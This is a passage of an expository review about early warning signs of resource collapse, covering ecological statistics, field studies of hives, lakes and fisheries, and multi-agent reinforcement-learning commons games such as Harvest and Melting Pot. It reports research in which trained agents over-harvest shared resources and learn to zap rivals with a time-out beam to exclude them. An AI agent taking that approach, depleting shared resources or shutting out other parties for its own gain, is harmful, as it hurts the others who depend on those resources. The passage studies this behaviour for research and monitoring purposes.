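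Profits can carry this information because, in many fisheries, a day's fishing brings in less when fish are scarce. If profit is proportional to the stock, it has the same autocorrelation. In the GovSim lake, however, agents pay nothing to fish and receive the tonnage they request as long as enough fish remain, so catches reflect the stock only if the agents choose to respond to it.

Richter and Dakos also found that the warning signal can fade shortly before a collapse because some users try to save the resource. An observer could mistake this for recovery. For a group of AI agents, a fall in variance after weeks of increases would therefore be a poor reason to cancel an alarm.

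Farahbakhsh and colleagues found only a few studies that compared the two kinds of data. In those, social measures such as average profits, catch per unit of effort and the share of conservationists were the only reliable indicators. All this evidence comes from models, and the choice of measure depends on how the harvesters behave. In many of the models reviewed in *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, high harvest rates or fast social learning make both the resource and people's opinions oscillate. These oscillations can raise the variance without a collapse.

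### Collapses that give no signal

The theory assumes that conditions worsen slowly enough for signs of weakening to appear. Boettiger and Hastings describe three ways this can fail: a large outside shock can push the stock past the tipping point, an unlucky run of ordinary fluctuations can do the same, or conditions can change too fast for a trend to appear.

Past fluctuations in a stock can't warn of a sudden change in policy, a limitation especially relevant to learned agents. Suppose the fleet in the example fishery has taken 6.25 tons a year for decades, then switches to 20. The autocorrelation stays at 0.70 until the switch. After it, the stock has no stable level and falls from 85 tons to nothing in about eight and a half years. The earlier fluctuations give no warning because the fishery was safe when they occurred. Comparing the catch with the maximum sustainable yield would still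 reveal the danger.

A collapse can also come without warning signs when conditions change slowly. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, simulated a prey species with juveniles and adults, and a predator that eats only the adults. They raised the predator's death rate in small steps until the predator population collapsed. At each step they ran the simulation for 60,000 time units and measured the fluctuations over the last 50,000, so a shortage of data cannot explain the lack of warning.

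The predators, which were about to collapse, showed no warning signs under any of the four patterns of random disturbance in the main experiment. Juvenile prey showed them when the disturbances affected only juveniles or affected all three groups independently. No population showed them when the disturbances affected only adult prey or affected all three groups in the same way.

Near a tipping point, the system recovers more slowly only from a particular combination of changes, called the dominant eigenvector. In this model, that combination is almost entirely a change in the number of juveniles. Disturbances to the adults push the system in other directions, and it recovers from those faster as the collapse approaches. Boerlijst and colleagues note that people who monitor marine fish often count only the older ones, and so could miss a signal among juveniles.

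In a model that tracks only a lake's total fish stock, a warning signal cannot be confined to the juveniles, because the model does not count them separately. But a group of adaptive agents adds other variables, such as how much each agent trusts the others to hold back. If that trust is the variable that recovers slowly, measurements of the fish alone could miss the signal.

Some populations even become steadier before they collapse. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which the prey fluctuate chaotically and their variance falls as predation approaches the level that wipes them out. They also describe systems that slow down but do not then change suddenly. Rising variance is evidence of approaching collapse only if there is reason to think the resource has the right kind of tipping point.

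### Why past collapses make the signals look better

Researchers often test warning signals on records that end in a known collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that choosing records this way can create signals where none should exist.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, with a threshold below which a population dies out. Nothing was pushing the populations towards a tipping point, but 266 of them crossed the threshold by chance. For each of these, they took a stretch of data that ended before the crossing and used Kendall's τ to measure whether variance and autocorrelation were rising. Kendall's τ is positive when later values tend to be higher than earlier ones. Many of the populations that collapsed had much higher values of τ than populations in a random sample of the simulations.

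A stable population tends to return to its usual level, so it can reach the threshold only through a rapid series of steps in the same direction. Such a series raises the autocorrelation and the variance. The series appears in the record just before the collapse, but when a population starts to move this way, it usually recovers.

The title refers to a prosecutor's mistake of treating the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Similarly, the share of collapses preceded by a signal is not the same as the share of signals followed by a collapse. Researchers can easily avoid this error in simulations by keeping the runs that survived and counting the signals in those too.

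Even an unbiased test can produce mostly false alarms if collapse is rare. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of approaching collapses, raises a false alarm in 10 percent of safe groups, and is used where 5 percent of groups are heading for collapse. The chance that an alarm is right is

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

If 50 of 1,000 groups are heading for collapse, and a test flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 safe groups, only 40 of its 135 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the observer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 4 percent without missing more collapses. If half of all groups were heading for collapse, 89 percent of the original test's alarms would be correct. A success rate measured in simulations designed to collapse often may therefore be a poor guide to the test's performance in a safer setting.

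Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 12 rounds had a 10 percent false-alarm rate and the tests were independent, a safe group would have a 72 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm. The real figure would usually be lower, since successive tests share much of their data.

An alarm that is only 30 percent likely to be right may still be worth acting on. If a temporary cut in the harvest would prevent the collapse, the cut is worthwhile on average when the loss from a collapse would be more than about 3.4 times the loss from the cut.

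### How many readings the statistics require

Masuda points out that even one reliable estimate of variance takes many samples, which the observer has to collect while conditions stay nearly constant. A standard approximation gives the relative error of a variance estimated from n readings with lag-1 autocorrelation φ:

relative error ≈ √((2/n) × (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²))

To estimate the variance to within about 20 percent, an observer needs about 150 readings when the example fleet takes 6.25 tons a year, and about 500 when it takes 12. Near the tipping point each reading resembles the last and adds little information, so the observer needs more readings as the signal grows. Taking readings more often helps little for the same reason.

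A 12-round simulation falls far short of this. With 12 readings at the 12-ton catch, the formula gives an error larger than the variance itself. The estimated autocorrelation would also be too low on average, nearer 0.6 for a true value of 0.90.

To look for a trend, the observer has to divide the record further. Boettiger and Hastings calculated the statistics in a moving window half as long as the whole record. In a 12-round run, each window holds six readings, so the observer gets the first estimate after round 6 and a second to compare it with after round 7. By then, the GovSim groups that wanted 55 and 51 tons a month would have emptied their lakes, in rounds 4 and 6 respectively.

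Longer records do not guarantee that a method will detect an approaching collapse. In *Quantifying Limits*, Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a tipping point to each of three records. They then simulated 500 new series from each model and counted how many of the approaching collapses each method could detect with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

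| Record behind the simulated series | Readings | Detected from rising variance | Detected by comparing fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice-core climate record | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

On the series based on the longest record, rising variance detected no more than 5 percent of collapses at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing. Comparing fitted models worked better, but the test series came from the same equations that the method fits, so collapse could be harder to detect in a real system.

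Researchers who study simulated agents can avoid some of these limits by running many copies of the same group and measuring the variance across copies in each round. About 50 independent copies would give a variance estimate with an error of 20 percent, without a moving window. The copies would need random variation, either in the regrowth or in the agents' choices.

They also usually know the regrowth rule. Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, argue that combining knowledge of a system's structure with the data can shorten the record needed for a warning. In the example fishery, an observer who knows the growth curve needs only the agents' response to the stock to calculate the recovery rate. If the total catch falls from 12 tons to 11.9 when the stock falls from 60 tons to 59, the agents contribute 0.1 to the recovery rate and regrowth contributes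 another 0.1. Two readings would be enough if the agents were perfectly consistent, but erratic agents would require more readings, taken at a range of stock levels.

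## How warning signs performed in real fisheries, lakes and bee colonies

Honey bee colonies seem well suited to testing critical slowing down, because a cheap sensor can record a hive's temperature every few minutes for months, giving far more readings than most ecological records contain. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on ten hives in northern Italy. The expected trends often appeared, but in healthy colonies as well as dying ones.

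### Ten hives

The hives stood in two groups of five, 4 km apart so that parasites would rarely spread between them. The researchers treated one group against the mite *Varroa destructor* and left the other untreated. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed. From August to November 2018, a probe in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes.

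Proverbio and colleagues calculated each day's statistics using only the data available up to that day, as a beekeeper would have to. They then scored how well each statistic's trend separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the trend was more typical of the survivors.

| Trend | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
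|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A fall in temperature scored 0.66, better than either sign of slowing down, but ten hives are too few to give that score much weight. The researchers chose the alarm threshold for mean temperature that worked best in hindsight, and counted an alarm when a hive stayed beyond it for at least five days. With the 20-minute readings, all ten hives set off the alarm, including the six that survived. With daily averages, the alarm caught only two of the four collapses and still went off for all six survivors. The researchers could not tell how much warning the correct alarms gave, because they counted the bees only about once a month and could not date the collapses precisely.

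One problem is that temperature is a poor measure of the number of bees. Bees keep the hive near 35°C in summer, and in several hives the temperature held steady between August and October while the colony shrank. The temperature then fell in both healthy and dying colonies as winter approached. Temperature fluctuations were also strongly autocorrelated from the start, so autocorrelation had little room to rise further.

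Even better sensors would have taken too long to detect a reliable warning, because an infested bee colony can collapse within one or two years. In a simulated colony whose foragers died at a gradually increasing rate, a year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal at any sampling frequency. Reliable trends needed about 1,600 days of data at each of ten death rates.

### Nine lakes

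The bee study is small, but warning signs did little better in a much larger test on lakes. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) assembled long plankton records from nine lakes around the world. Before testing warning signs, they checked which records contained the kind of tipping point the theory assumes. They looked for a sudden jump in plankton over time, a matching jump when they plotted plankton against temperature and nutrients, and evidence of two alternative states.

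Only four of the lakes passed, each in either its plant or its animal plankton but not both. Several others had changed abruptly in other ways. This gave the researchers 44 series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. They could therefore count false alarms as well as hits, whereas studies that use only records of known collapses cannot count false alarms.

The table shows results for two methods. The first is the indicator with the best all-round performance, which finds the combination of plankton records with the strongest autocorrelation. The second is EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognize approaching transitions. EWSNet has two versions, one trained on rescaled data and the other on data that were not rescaled.

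| Method | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined autocorrelation | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Combined autocorrelation | Yearly | 70% | 48% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |

The unscaled version of EWSNet detected nearly every transition because it flagged most series. At its monthly rates, it would flag about 40 of the 44 series with a transition and 194 of the 242 without one, so 17 percent of its alarms would be correct. Picking series at random would do almost as well, at 15 percent.

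These figures may overstate how well the methods work, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the data preparation that gave each method the most hits on the lakes with transitions. They also deliberately tested EWSNet without adjusting it to the system under study, although its developers recommend doing so, and the figures may therefore understate its performance. The sorting of the lakes is a best guess, because records alone cannot establish what caused a shift.

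### Fish stocks

Rising variance is harder to interpret in fisheries than in lakes or hives. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) review evidence that fishing itself makes a stock fluctuate more, whether or not the stock is near a tipping point, so rising variance could reflect only heavier fishing. They recommend comparing any trend with what a stable but heavily fished stock would produce.

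The review covers the cod of the northwest Atlantic, which collapsed in the early 1990s. In the decade before, the number of young fish joining the stock became more variable and the autocorrelation of the spawning stock rose, as expected from the theory. But those trends were no stronger than chance could produce, and researchers had chosen the record because it ended in collapse. Peruvian anchovy showed no such signs before their collapse in the early 1970s, when an El Niño abruptly cut off the nutrients that fed them.

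Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider the Baltic Sea the best marine case. Warning signals appeared there three to five years before the food web reorganized in the late 1980s, in an analysis that used only data from before a fixed cut-off date. But the researchers already knew the outcome. In their review, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes found no marine study in which anyone had set the alarm threshold in advance and then waited to see whether it was right.

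### Paramecium under pressure

Warning signs have worked better in experiments, where researchers can apply pressure slowly and keep an untouched population for comparison. Boettiger and colleagues describe laboratory populations of yeast and of cyanobacteria that recovered more slowly as they neared a tipping point. They also describe an experiment in which researchers added predatory fish to one lake and used a neighbouring lake as the control.

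Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment*, tested whether individuals' behaviour changes even earlier than these statistics. They raised *Paramecium caudatum*, a swimming single-celled organism, in 30 small dishes. A robotic camera filmed each dish every three hours, about eight times per generation, and software counted the cells and measured their speed and length. Ten dishes received a little more copper sulfate each day, ten received five predatory flatworms all at once, and ten were controls. They defined collapse as a fall below 10 percent of the population's earlier size.

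All ten polluted populations collapsed. The table shows when each measure parted from the controls, on average, in generations of about 23 hours.

| Change | Generations after pollution began | Generations before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming slowed | 3.18 | 2.16 |
| Body length fell | 3.96 | 1.38 |
| Population size became more variable | 4.21 | 1.13 |
| Population size fell | 4.83 | 0.51 |
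| Collapse | 5.34 | |

Copper interferes with feeding, so the cells probably ran short of energy and slowed down before they shrank and stopped reproducing. The drop in speed gave about one generation more warning than the best statistical signal, and four times as much warning as the population count.

The flatworms produced no such sequence. The population began to shrink as soon as the flatworms arrived, and neither speed nor body length showed a clear trend. Cerini and colleagues had expected this, because individuals under sudden, sustained pressure die before they can adjust.

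The lead times in the table are somewhat optimistic because they come from smooth curves fitted to the whole experiment and averaged over ten dishes. An observer watching one population in real time would have neither the later data nor the average. A second statistical method also found that speed and length changed first, but so close together that the order of those two changes is uncertain. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, because no polluted population slowed down and then recovered.

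Even with those reservations, it is a good argument for watching behaviour before abundance when pressure builds gradually. The *Paramecium* cells slowed down because something was harming them. In a fishery, an observer can also watch the fishers, whose behaviour causes the harm.

### Full nets from an emptying sea

The observer still has to choose the right behaviour to watch. Fisheries managers often rely on the catch per unit of effort, such as the number of fish per angler trip, because boats record it anyway and a scientific survey is expensive. The Gordon–Schaefer model assumes that this catch rate is proportional to the stock. The more general relation is

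catch rate = qN^β

where N is the size of the stock and q a constant. When β is 1, the catch rate falls as fast as the stock. When β is below 1 it falls more slowly, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability.

If β is 0.3 and the stock loses 80 percent of its fish, the catch rate falls by only about 38 percent, to 0.62 (0.2^0.3) of its original value.

| Stock remaining | Catch rate, β = 1 | Catch rate, β = 0.7 | Catch rate, β = 0.3 |
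|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 81% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

A manager who waits for the catch rate to fall by 10 percent would act after the stock had lost 10 percent of its fish if β were 1, but 30 percent if β were 0.3.

Hyperstability also speeds up the decline. If a fleet catches 10 percent of a full stock each year and never changes its effort, then once the stock has fallen by 80 percent, at β = 0.3, it catches 31 percent of what is left a year. To the crews, fishing seems only somewhat worse.

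When catch rates stay high while a fish population shrinks, the usual cause is that the fish gather. *The Potential for Spatial Distribution Indices to Signal Thresholds* explains that the survivors concentrate in the best habitat, which puts a larger share of them within reach of the nets. Crews that know these places can keep filling their holds. Another possible cause is that unsuccessful anglers give up and leave only the skilled ones. A whole-lake experiment covered in Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Study Looks At ‘Hyperstability’ Where Recreational Fishing Catch Rates High* found that the cause there was the gathering of fish, not the loss of less skilled anglers.

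*Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* (Harley, Myers and Dunn, 2001) measured how common the problem is by comparing 297 series of catch rates with independent estimates from research trawls. The average β was between 0.64 and 0.75 in each of the three groups of fish, and simulations suggested that these estimates were about 10 percent too high. At those values, an 80 percent loss of stock lowers the catch rate by 64 to 70 percent, which is probably large enough to notice. Smaller declines are harder to detect because catch rates are noisy. Even in flatfish, which had the most precise records, the typical error was about 42 percent of the value, so a manager would need several years of data to be confident of a moderate decline.

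Cod were on average the least hyperstable of the three groups, yet the most notorious example of hyperstability is the northern cod off Newfoundland, whose fishery Canada closed in 1992. Rose and Kulka reported in 1999 that the catch rate there had risen while the stock declined, as the remaining cod packed together and the fleet followed them. A positive β cannot describe this, because it would mean that the catch rate fell with the stock.

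In *The illusion of plenty*, Erisman, Allen and colleagues (2011) studied barred sand bass and kelp bass in southern California, where only recreational anglers may catch them. About 80 percent of each year's catch on passenger fishing boats came from the spawning months, when the bass form large groups in predictable places. For an independent measure of the stocks, the researchers used counts of fish drawn in with the cooling water at three power stations, from 1,086 surveys between 1980 and 2008. For kelp bass they also had divers' counts from two reefs.

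Anglers caught about as many barred sand bass per trip in 2003 as in 1963, even though the power-station surveys recorded a declining population over the last two decades of that period. The catch rate dropped only after 2003, far too late to serve as a warning. Kelp bass catch rates declined throughout, but more slowly than the population. The power stations mostly caught fish just short of maturity, which might have biased the counts, but the kelp bass counts agreed with what the divers saw. Erisman and colleagues blame the collapses on both overfishing of the spawning groups and environmental changes.

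### Steady rewards and shrinking stocks

An artificial agent's reward per step is its catch rate, and it can be even less informative than an angler's. A GovSim agent with a fixed request has a β of zero until the fish run out. In the group that requests 51 tons every month, each of the five agents gets 10.2 tons a month for five months while the stock shrinks. Rewards first drop in the sixth month, as the group empties the lake, so the lead time is zero. Steady reward per step is therefore not evidence of a steady stock, and this also applies to the reward curves that researchers plot for trained agents.

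Simulations in which agents must search for the resource can hide a decline in another way. *Joint estimation of crown of thorns (Acanthaster planci) densities*, a study of divers who cull starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, notes that hyperstability is likely when animals are clustered and take longer to handle than to find. Suppose an agent needs one step to find a fish and nine to process it. If the stock falls by 80 percent and each search takes five times as long, a catch takes 14 steps instead of 10, so the reward per step falls by only 29 percent. An observer who logs searching and processing separately would notice the decline long before one who logs only the reward.

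How far the field results carry over to artificial agents is uncertain, because none of these records includes a harvester's policy. Mites and copper do not respond to the state of the population they are destroying. Anglers do, but the California data consist of monthly bass catches for a whole fleet, under a daily limit of ten fish per person in place since 1959. These totals don't show how many bass each angler would have taken from a visibly depleted stock or without the limit. Researchers can reset a simulated lake and run the same agents again, but they cannot restore the bass of 1980 and let the same anglers fish them again.

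## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

Much of the research on how trained agents share a resource uses Harvest, an orchard game that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents eventually learned to keep the orchard alive, but largely by excluding one another from it.

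### How Harvest works

Harvest is a gridworld, a map of squares on which agents move one square at a time. Each agent sees only part of the map and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. At each step, the chance that an eaten apple regrows on the same square depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
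|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 0 | 0% | never regrows |

If the agents clear a whole patch, it stays bare until the orchard resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports rewards for a two-agent version. Each agent earned about 0.3 per step when both sometimes waited for apples to regrow, and about 0.06 when both stripped the orchard and stunned each other.

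Every agent can stun others with a "time-out beam". In the 2017 game, an agent hit by the beam leaves the map for 25 steps. The hit carries no reward or penalty, but the agent in time-out collects nothing, and the one that fired has spent time aiming instead of collecting.

### Four measures of a group

An agent's own reward turned out to be a poor guide to what the group was doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the group as a whole. For N agents and an episode of T steps, let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i and tᵢ the average step at which that agent received its rewards. Then, averaging over episodes,

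efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

equality = 1 − ΣΣ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ)

sustainability = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N

peace = (NT − total steps spent in time-out) / T

Efficiency is the group's reward per step. Equality is 1 when all agents collect the same amount, and peace is the average number of agents in play.

The sustainability measure is high when agents are still collecting apples late in the episode, so observers can calculate it only after the episode ends. Suppose two groups each eat one apple per step. One continues for all 1,000 steps and scores about 500. The other runs out of apples at step 500 and scores about 250. A running average of collection times would be the same for both groups at every step up to 500, when the second group has no apples left.

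*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) uses "sustainability" in a different sense. Its "Sustainability Index" for Harvest multiplies equality by the group's total reward. If five agents collect 100 apples each, the index is 500 whether they spread the harvest over the whole episode or deplete the orchard halfway through.

### From poor foragers to armed ones

The 2017 agents learned independently, each with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. At first they moved at random and ate apples only when they came across them. The orchard stayed full, and the group's total harvest was close to the highest it would reach.

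Over roughly 900 episodes, the agents learned to head for dense clusters of apples. The harvest then collapsed because they had become good enough at collecting apples to strip the orchard about halfway through an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered. Agents had learned that when apples were scarce, they could fire at a rival to remove it and take the apples for themselves. They then began firing when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

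The sustainability measure was already declining during the first 900 episodes, while apples remained plentiful throughout each one, so monitoring it during training could have given some warning of the collapse. But such a decline does not reliably predict collapse. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a measure labelled TD, apparently the time to depletion, also dropped early in training as agents learned to harvest efficiently, but it then rose and levelled off at 500, with apples lasting to the end of each run.

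An observer also cannot count on the late recovery. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) trained five agents in the same kind of game with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far a policy changes in one update. The agents reached the over-harvesting phase and stayed there, even with prolonged training. The three phases are best read as the history of one set of learners, since not every group passes through all of them.

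### An orchard protected by exclusion

Two further experiments support the view that the beam kept the apples from running out. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without it, the final sustainability score was considerably lower and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. In the other experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It took over a small territory, drove the others out and kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map.

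The armed agent harvested with restraint only where it had no competition. It was in effect the sole owner there, so its restraint is weak evidence about how it would harvest among eleven rivals.

Exclusion also lowers the number of harvesters. Twelve agents have 12,000 agent-steps in an episode. If they score 240 hits, they lose 6,000 of those steps, leaving an average of six agents in play. Suppose those six take 80 percent of what the orchard can replace. At the same individual rate, all twelve would take 160 percent. An observer can make this adjustment during the episode by multiplying the harvest ratio by the total number of agents, N, and dividing by the number in play. The result is a rough estimate because each agent may find fewer apples in a crowded orchard.

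A more direct test would be to freeze the trained policies, disable the beam and run the agents again in the same orchard. If the apples survived, the agents must have been able to limit their harvesting without excluding each other. If the orchard collapsed, its earlier health had depended on the beam. A second run with the beam disabled and half the agents removed at random would help separate the effect of fewer harvesters from the effect of defended territories.

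The comparison in the 2017 paper is different because it used new agents trained without a beam. It shows what agents learn without exclusion, but doesn't show how agents that learned to rely on exclusion behave when it stops. Those agents are unlikely to stop using the beam by themselves, because late in training, policies that used it earned more than policies that didn't, whatever the mix of the two in the group.

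### A fishery with two thresholds

The fishery that Danassis and colleagues built in 2021 has no territory to defend. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and the catch depends on effort and stock as in the Gordon–Schaefer model. If x is the stock left after the harvest, then

next stock = x · e^(r(1 − x/S₀))

where r is the growth rate and S₀ the level at which an unfished stock settles. Each unit of effort catches a fraction 1/(2S₀) of the stock, so N agents at full effort catch a fraction N/(2S₀).

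If that fraction is 1 or more, the fishery is empty after a single step. This happens when

S₀ ≤ N/2

which is the limit of immediate depletion. Above it, some fish escape. When the stock is very small, each step multiplies the survivors by almost e^r, so the fishery recovers from a low stock only if (1 − N/(2S₀))e^r is greater than 1. Rearranging gives the limit of sustainable harvesting:

S₀ = N e^r / (2(e^r − 1))

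When r = 1, this is about 0.79N. For 64 agents, the two limits are 32 and about 51. They describe the size of the fishery rather than the stock in any given round, so an observer can calculate them before the agents start fishing.

The same reasoning gives a limit on effort. Let m be S₀ divided by the limit of sustainable harvesting. A group that fishes with steady effort will empty the fishery if its average effort is above m. For example, with eight agents, m at 0.5 and r at 1, 48 percent effort reduces the stock to 72 percent of its unfished level after one step and 49 percent after three, before it settles at about 17 percent. At 52 percent effort, the stock falls to 66 percent after one step and 39 percent after three, and after about 120 steps it drops below the level that the study counts as depleted. Both stocks fall sharply at first, but only the second group's effort is above m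 from the start.

Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 64 agents with PPO in fisheries where m ranged from 0.2 to 1.2. They counted a run as sustainable if the stock lasted 500 steps. Without any means of coordination, groups of 32 and 64 sustained only fisheries large enough to survive full effort from every agent. In the smallest fishery that each of these groups sustained, all the agents fished at between two-thirds and full effort. The stock lasted all 500 steps in every run there, but the same steady effort would have emptied a fishery with m at 0.6.

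The researchers then gave every agent a common signal, a number unrelated to the fish that cycled through a fixed sequence. The signal widened the range of fisheries that groups could sustain by 46 percent on average. Groups of 8 and 16 failed only when m was 0.2 or 0.3, so they survived in some fisheries below the limit of immediate depletion (m = 0.63). Groups of 64 still failed at every m up to 0.8.

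The signal let agents take turns fishing. In one group of four, two agents fished on the signal's first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, four agents in the same fishery all fished at every step, at about 40 percent effort, below the 50 percent limit. Two agents with a three-number signal took turns fishing on two of the numbers and both rested on the third. An observer of such a group needs to follow the whole cycle, because a large catch just before a rest could set off a false alarm.

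A group that depends on a common signal might over-harvest if the signal stopped or reached its members at different times. Danassis and colleagues measured how strongly each policy's effort depended on the signal by feeding the policies made-up observations with each possible signal value and recording the resulting efforts. The dependence was strongest where fish were scarce. An observer with access to the policies could use the same method to test whether the agents would fish less or more after a poor recent catch, without affecting the fish stock.

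### Trained agents among strangers

Agents that learn together may also come to depend on one another's habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduces a set of tests for this. Researchers can train their agents on a map for as long as they like, but at test time some of the players are bots that the agents have never encountered. The agents cannot learn during the test, and their score is their own average reward, excluding the bots' rewards.

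Some tests combine trained agents with agents they did not train alongside, and either group can be the small minority. Other tests fill the map with copies of a single policy to find out what would happen if every agent followed it.

Apples regrow more slowly here than in the 2017 game. The chance that an apple regrows is 2.5 percent per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.5 percent with two, and 0.1 percent with one. At the lowest rate, the average wait is as long as an episode. The table gives average rewards on the open map, which has sixteen players. A3C and V-MPO are training algorithms. The bots in these tests harvest unsustainably and are quick to fire the beam.

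| Agents tested | No strangers | Two strangers | Six strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, trained on own reward | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| V-MPO, trained on own reward | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| A3C, trained on shared reward | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| V-MPO, trained on shared reward | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random movement | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Agents trained on their own reward earned about half as much as agents that moved at random, much like the skilled foragers in the 2017 work. Agents trained on the group's reward earned far more among themselves, but their earnings fell by about two-thirds when two of the sixteen agents in the group were strangers. Anyone who had watched only the original group would have overestimated how secure its harvest was. An observer would need to log the apples as well as the scores to tell how much of the loss came from ruined patches and how much from time-outs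 or from apples that the strangers ate first.

A group trained on shared reward with a third algorithm, OPRE, earned 64.0 per agent when its members played together, but 43.7 when all sixteen players were copies of one member. Some members apparently relied on others to behave differently from themselves.

On a second map, the apples grow in rooms that a single agent can guard. V-MPO agents trained on their own reward earned 99.4 each on this map, compared with 16.3 on the open map. The layouts differ, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, but the result fits the earlier evidence that selfish learners conserve resources when they can keep others away from them.

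Even the helpful bots in these tests had misleading records of behavior. On a third map, two agents have to guard a room together. Leibo and colleagues could not train agents to trust one another in this way, so during training they penalized some bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each of these bots learned to treat its half as private. It guarded its entrance and harvested carefully, so it would look trustworthy to a partner.

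*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) added bots that never fire the beam because their training penalized every use of it. These bots over-harvested. A lack of conflict therefore does not show that agents are restraining their harvest, and a peaceful group may need closer monitoring than a violent one.

### Signals available while apples remain

During an episode, it is useful to track the positions of the remaining apples as well as their number. For example, suppose two groups each start with ten separate patches of ten apples. If one group eats three apples from every patch and the other eats three entire patches, both leave 70 apples. The apples eaten by the first group can still regrow, but the 30 squares cleared by the second are lost for the rest of the episode. Counting the patches that are down to one or two apples would reveal this difference before those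 patches disappear.

Reward per step is also available throughout, but it can stay high while agents exhaust one patch after another. A map of exhausted areas shows depletion more directly. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) tracked the fraction of a resource grid that was recovering from harvests, and found that it was lower over time when agents had learned to back off from stressed areas. In some newer games, an observer would also have to separate harvesting from natural losses. For example, *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which language models can play, has regrowth rules that players are not told and apples that rot if uneaten.

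The most detailed step-by-step record of over-harvesting comes from an October 2026 study of reputation, Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents* (2026). Ten agents play Harvest, and each judges the others it can see, within an area of 11 by 11 squares. An agent gets a mark of −1 for eating one of the last two apples in the observer's view and +1 for standing next to one and leaving it. If no apples are in view, every visible agent gets −1. Firing at an agent in good standing also earns −1. Each observer then updates its opinion:

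new opinion = α × old opinion + (1 − α) × mark

where α sets how slowly opinions change. Agents may average their opinions with those of their neighbours or of the whole group. An agent's reputation is the average of recent opinions about it, and Wu and Silva added this to its reward during training.

Without reputations, the average return peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50, while the sustainability score fell from about 480 to 260. With reputations, returns passed 110 and the agents fired at one another less, so exclusion is a less likely explanation for the surviving apples than it was in 2017. But the agents were rewarded for a good reputation, and their restraint might not last without that reward.

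How widely agents shared their opinions also affected the results. When agents kept their opinions to themselves, sustainability varied widely between training runs, but returns varied much less. Groups collected similar numbers of apples at very different times, so their total rewards gave little indication of which groups were using up the orchard early. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the highest sustainability but also more inequality, perhaps because agents with bad reputations were hit repeatedly.

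The marks are available as soon as an agent eats and, unlike the four group measures, identify individuals. They are also crude. An agent at the edge of a large patch could get a bad mark if most of the patch lies outside the observer's view, and under the rule about empty surroundings, latecomers get bad marks along with the agents that ate the apples. Wu and Silva used reputation to change behaviour and did not test it as a warning of depletion. Testing it would require recording the marks without tying rewards to them, measuring how many steps before depletion they turned negative, and counting how often they turned negative in orchards that survived.

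## Fishing simulations played by groups of language models

Agents in Harvest need hundreds of training episodes, but a language model can play a fishing game from a written description, so even its first harvest shows something about how it treats the resource. In early tests, the first harvest often emptied the lake, leaving nothing to harvest afterward.

### A month of play and six measures

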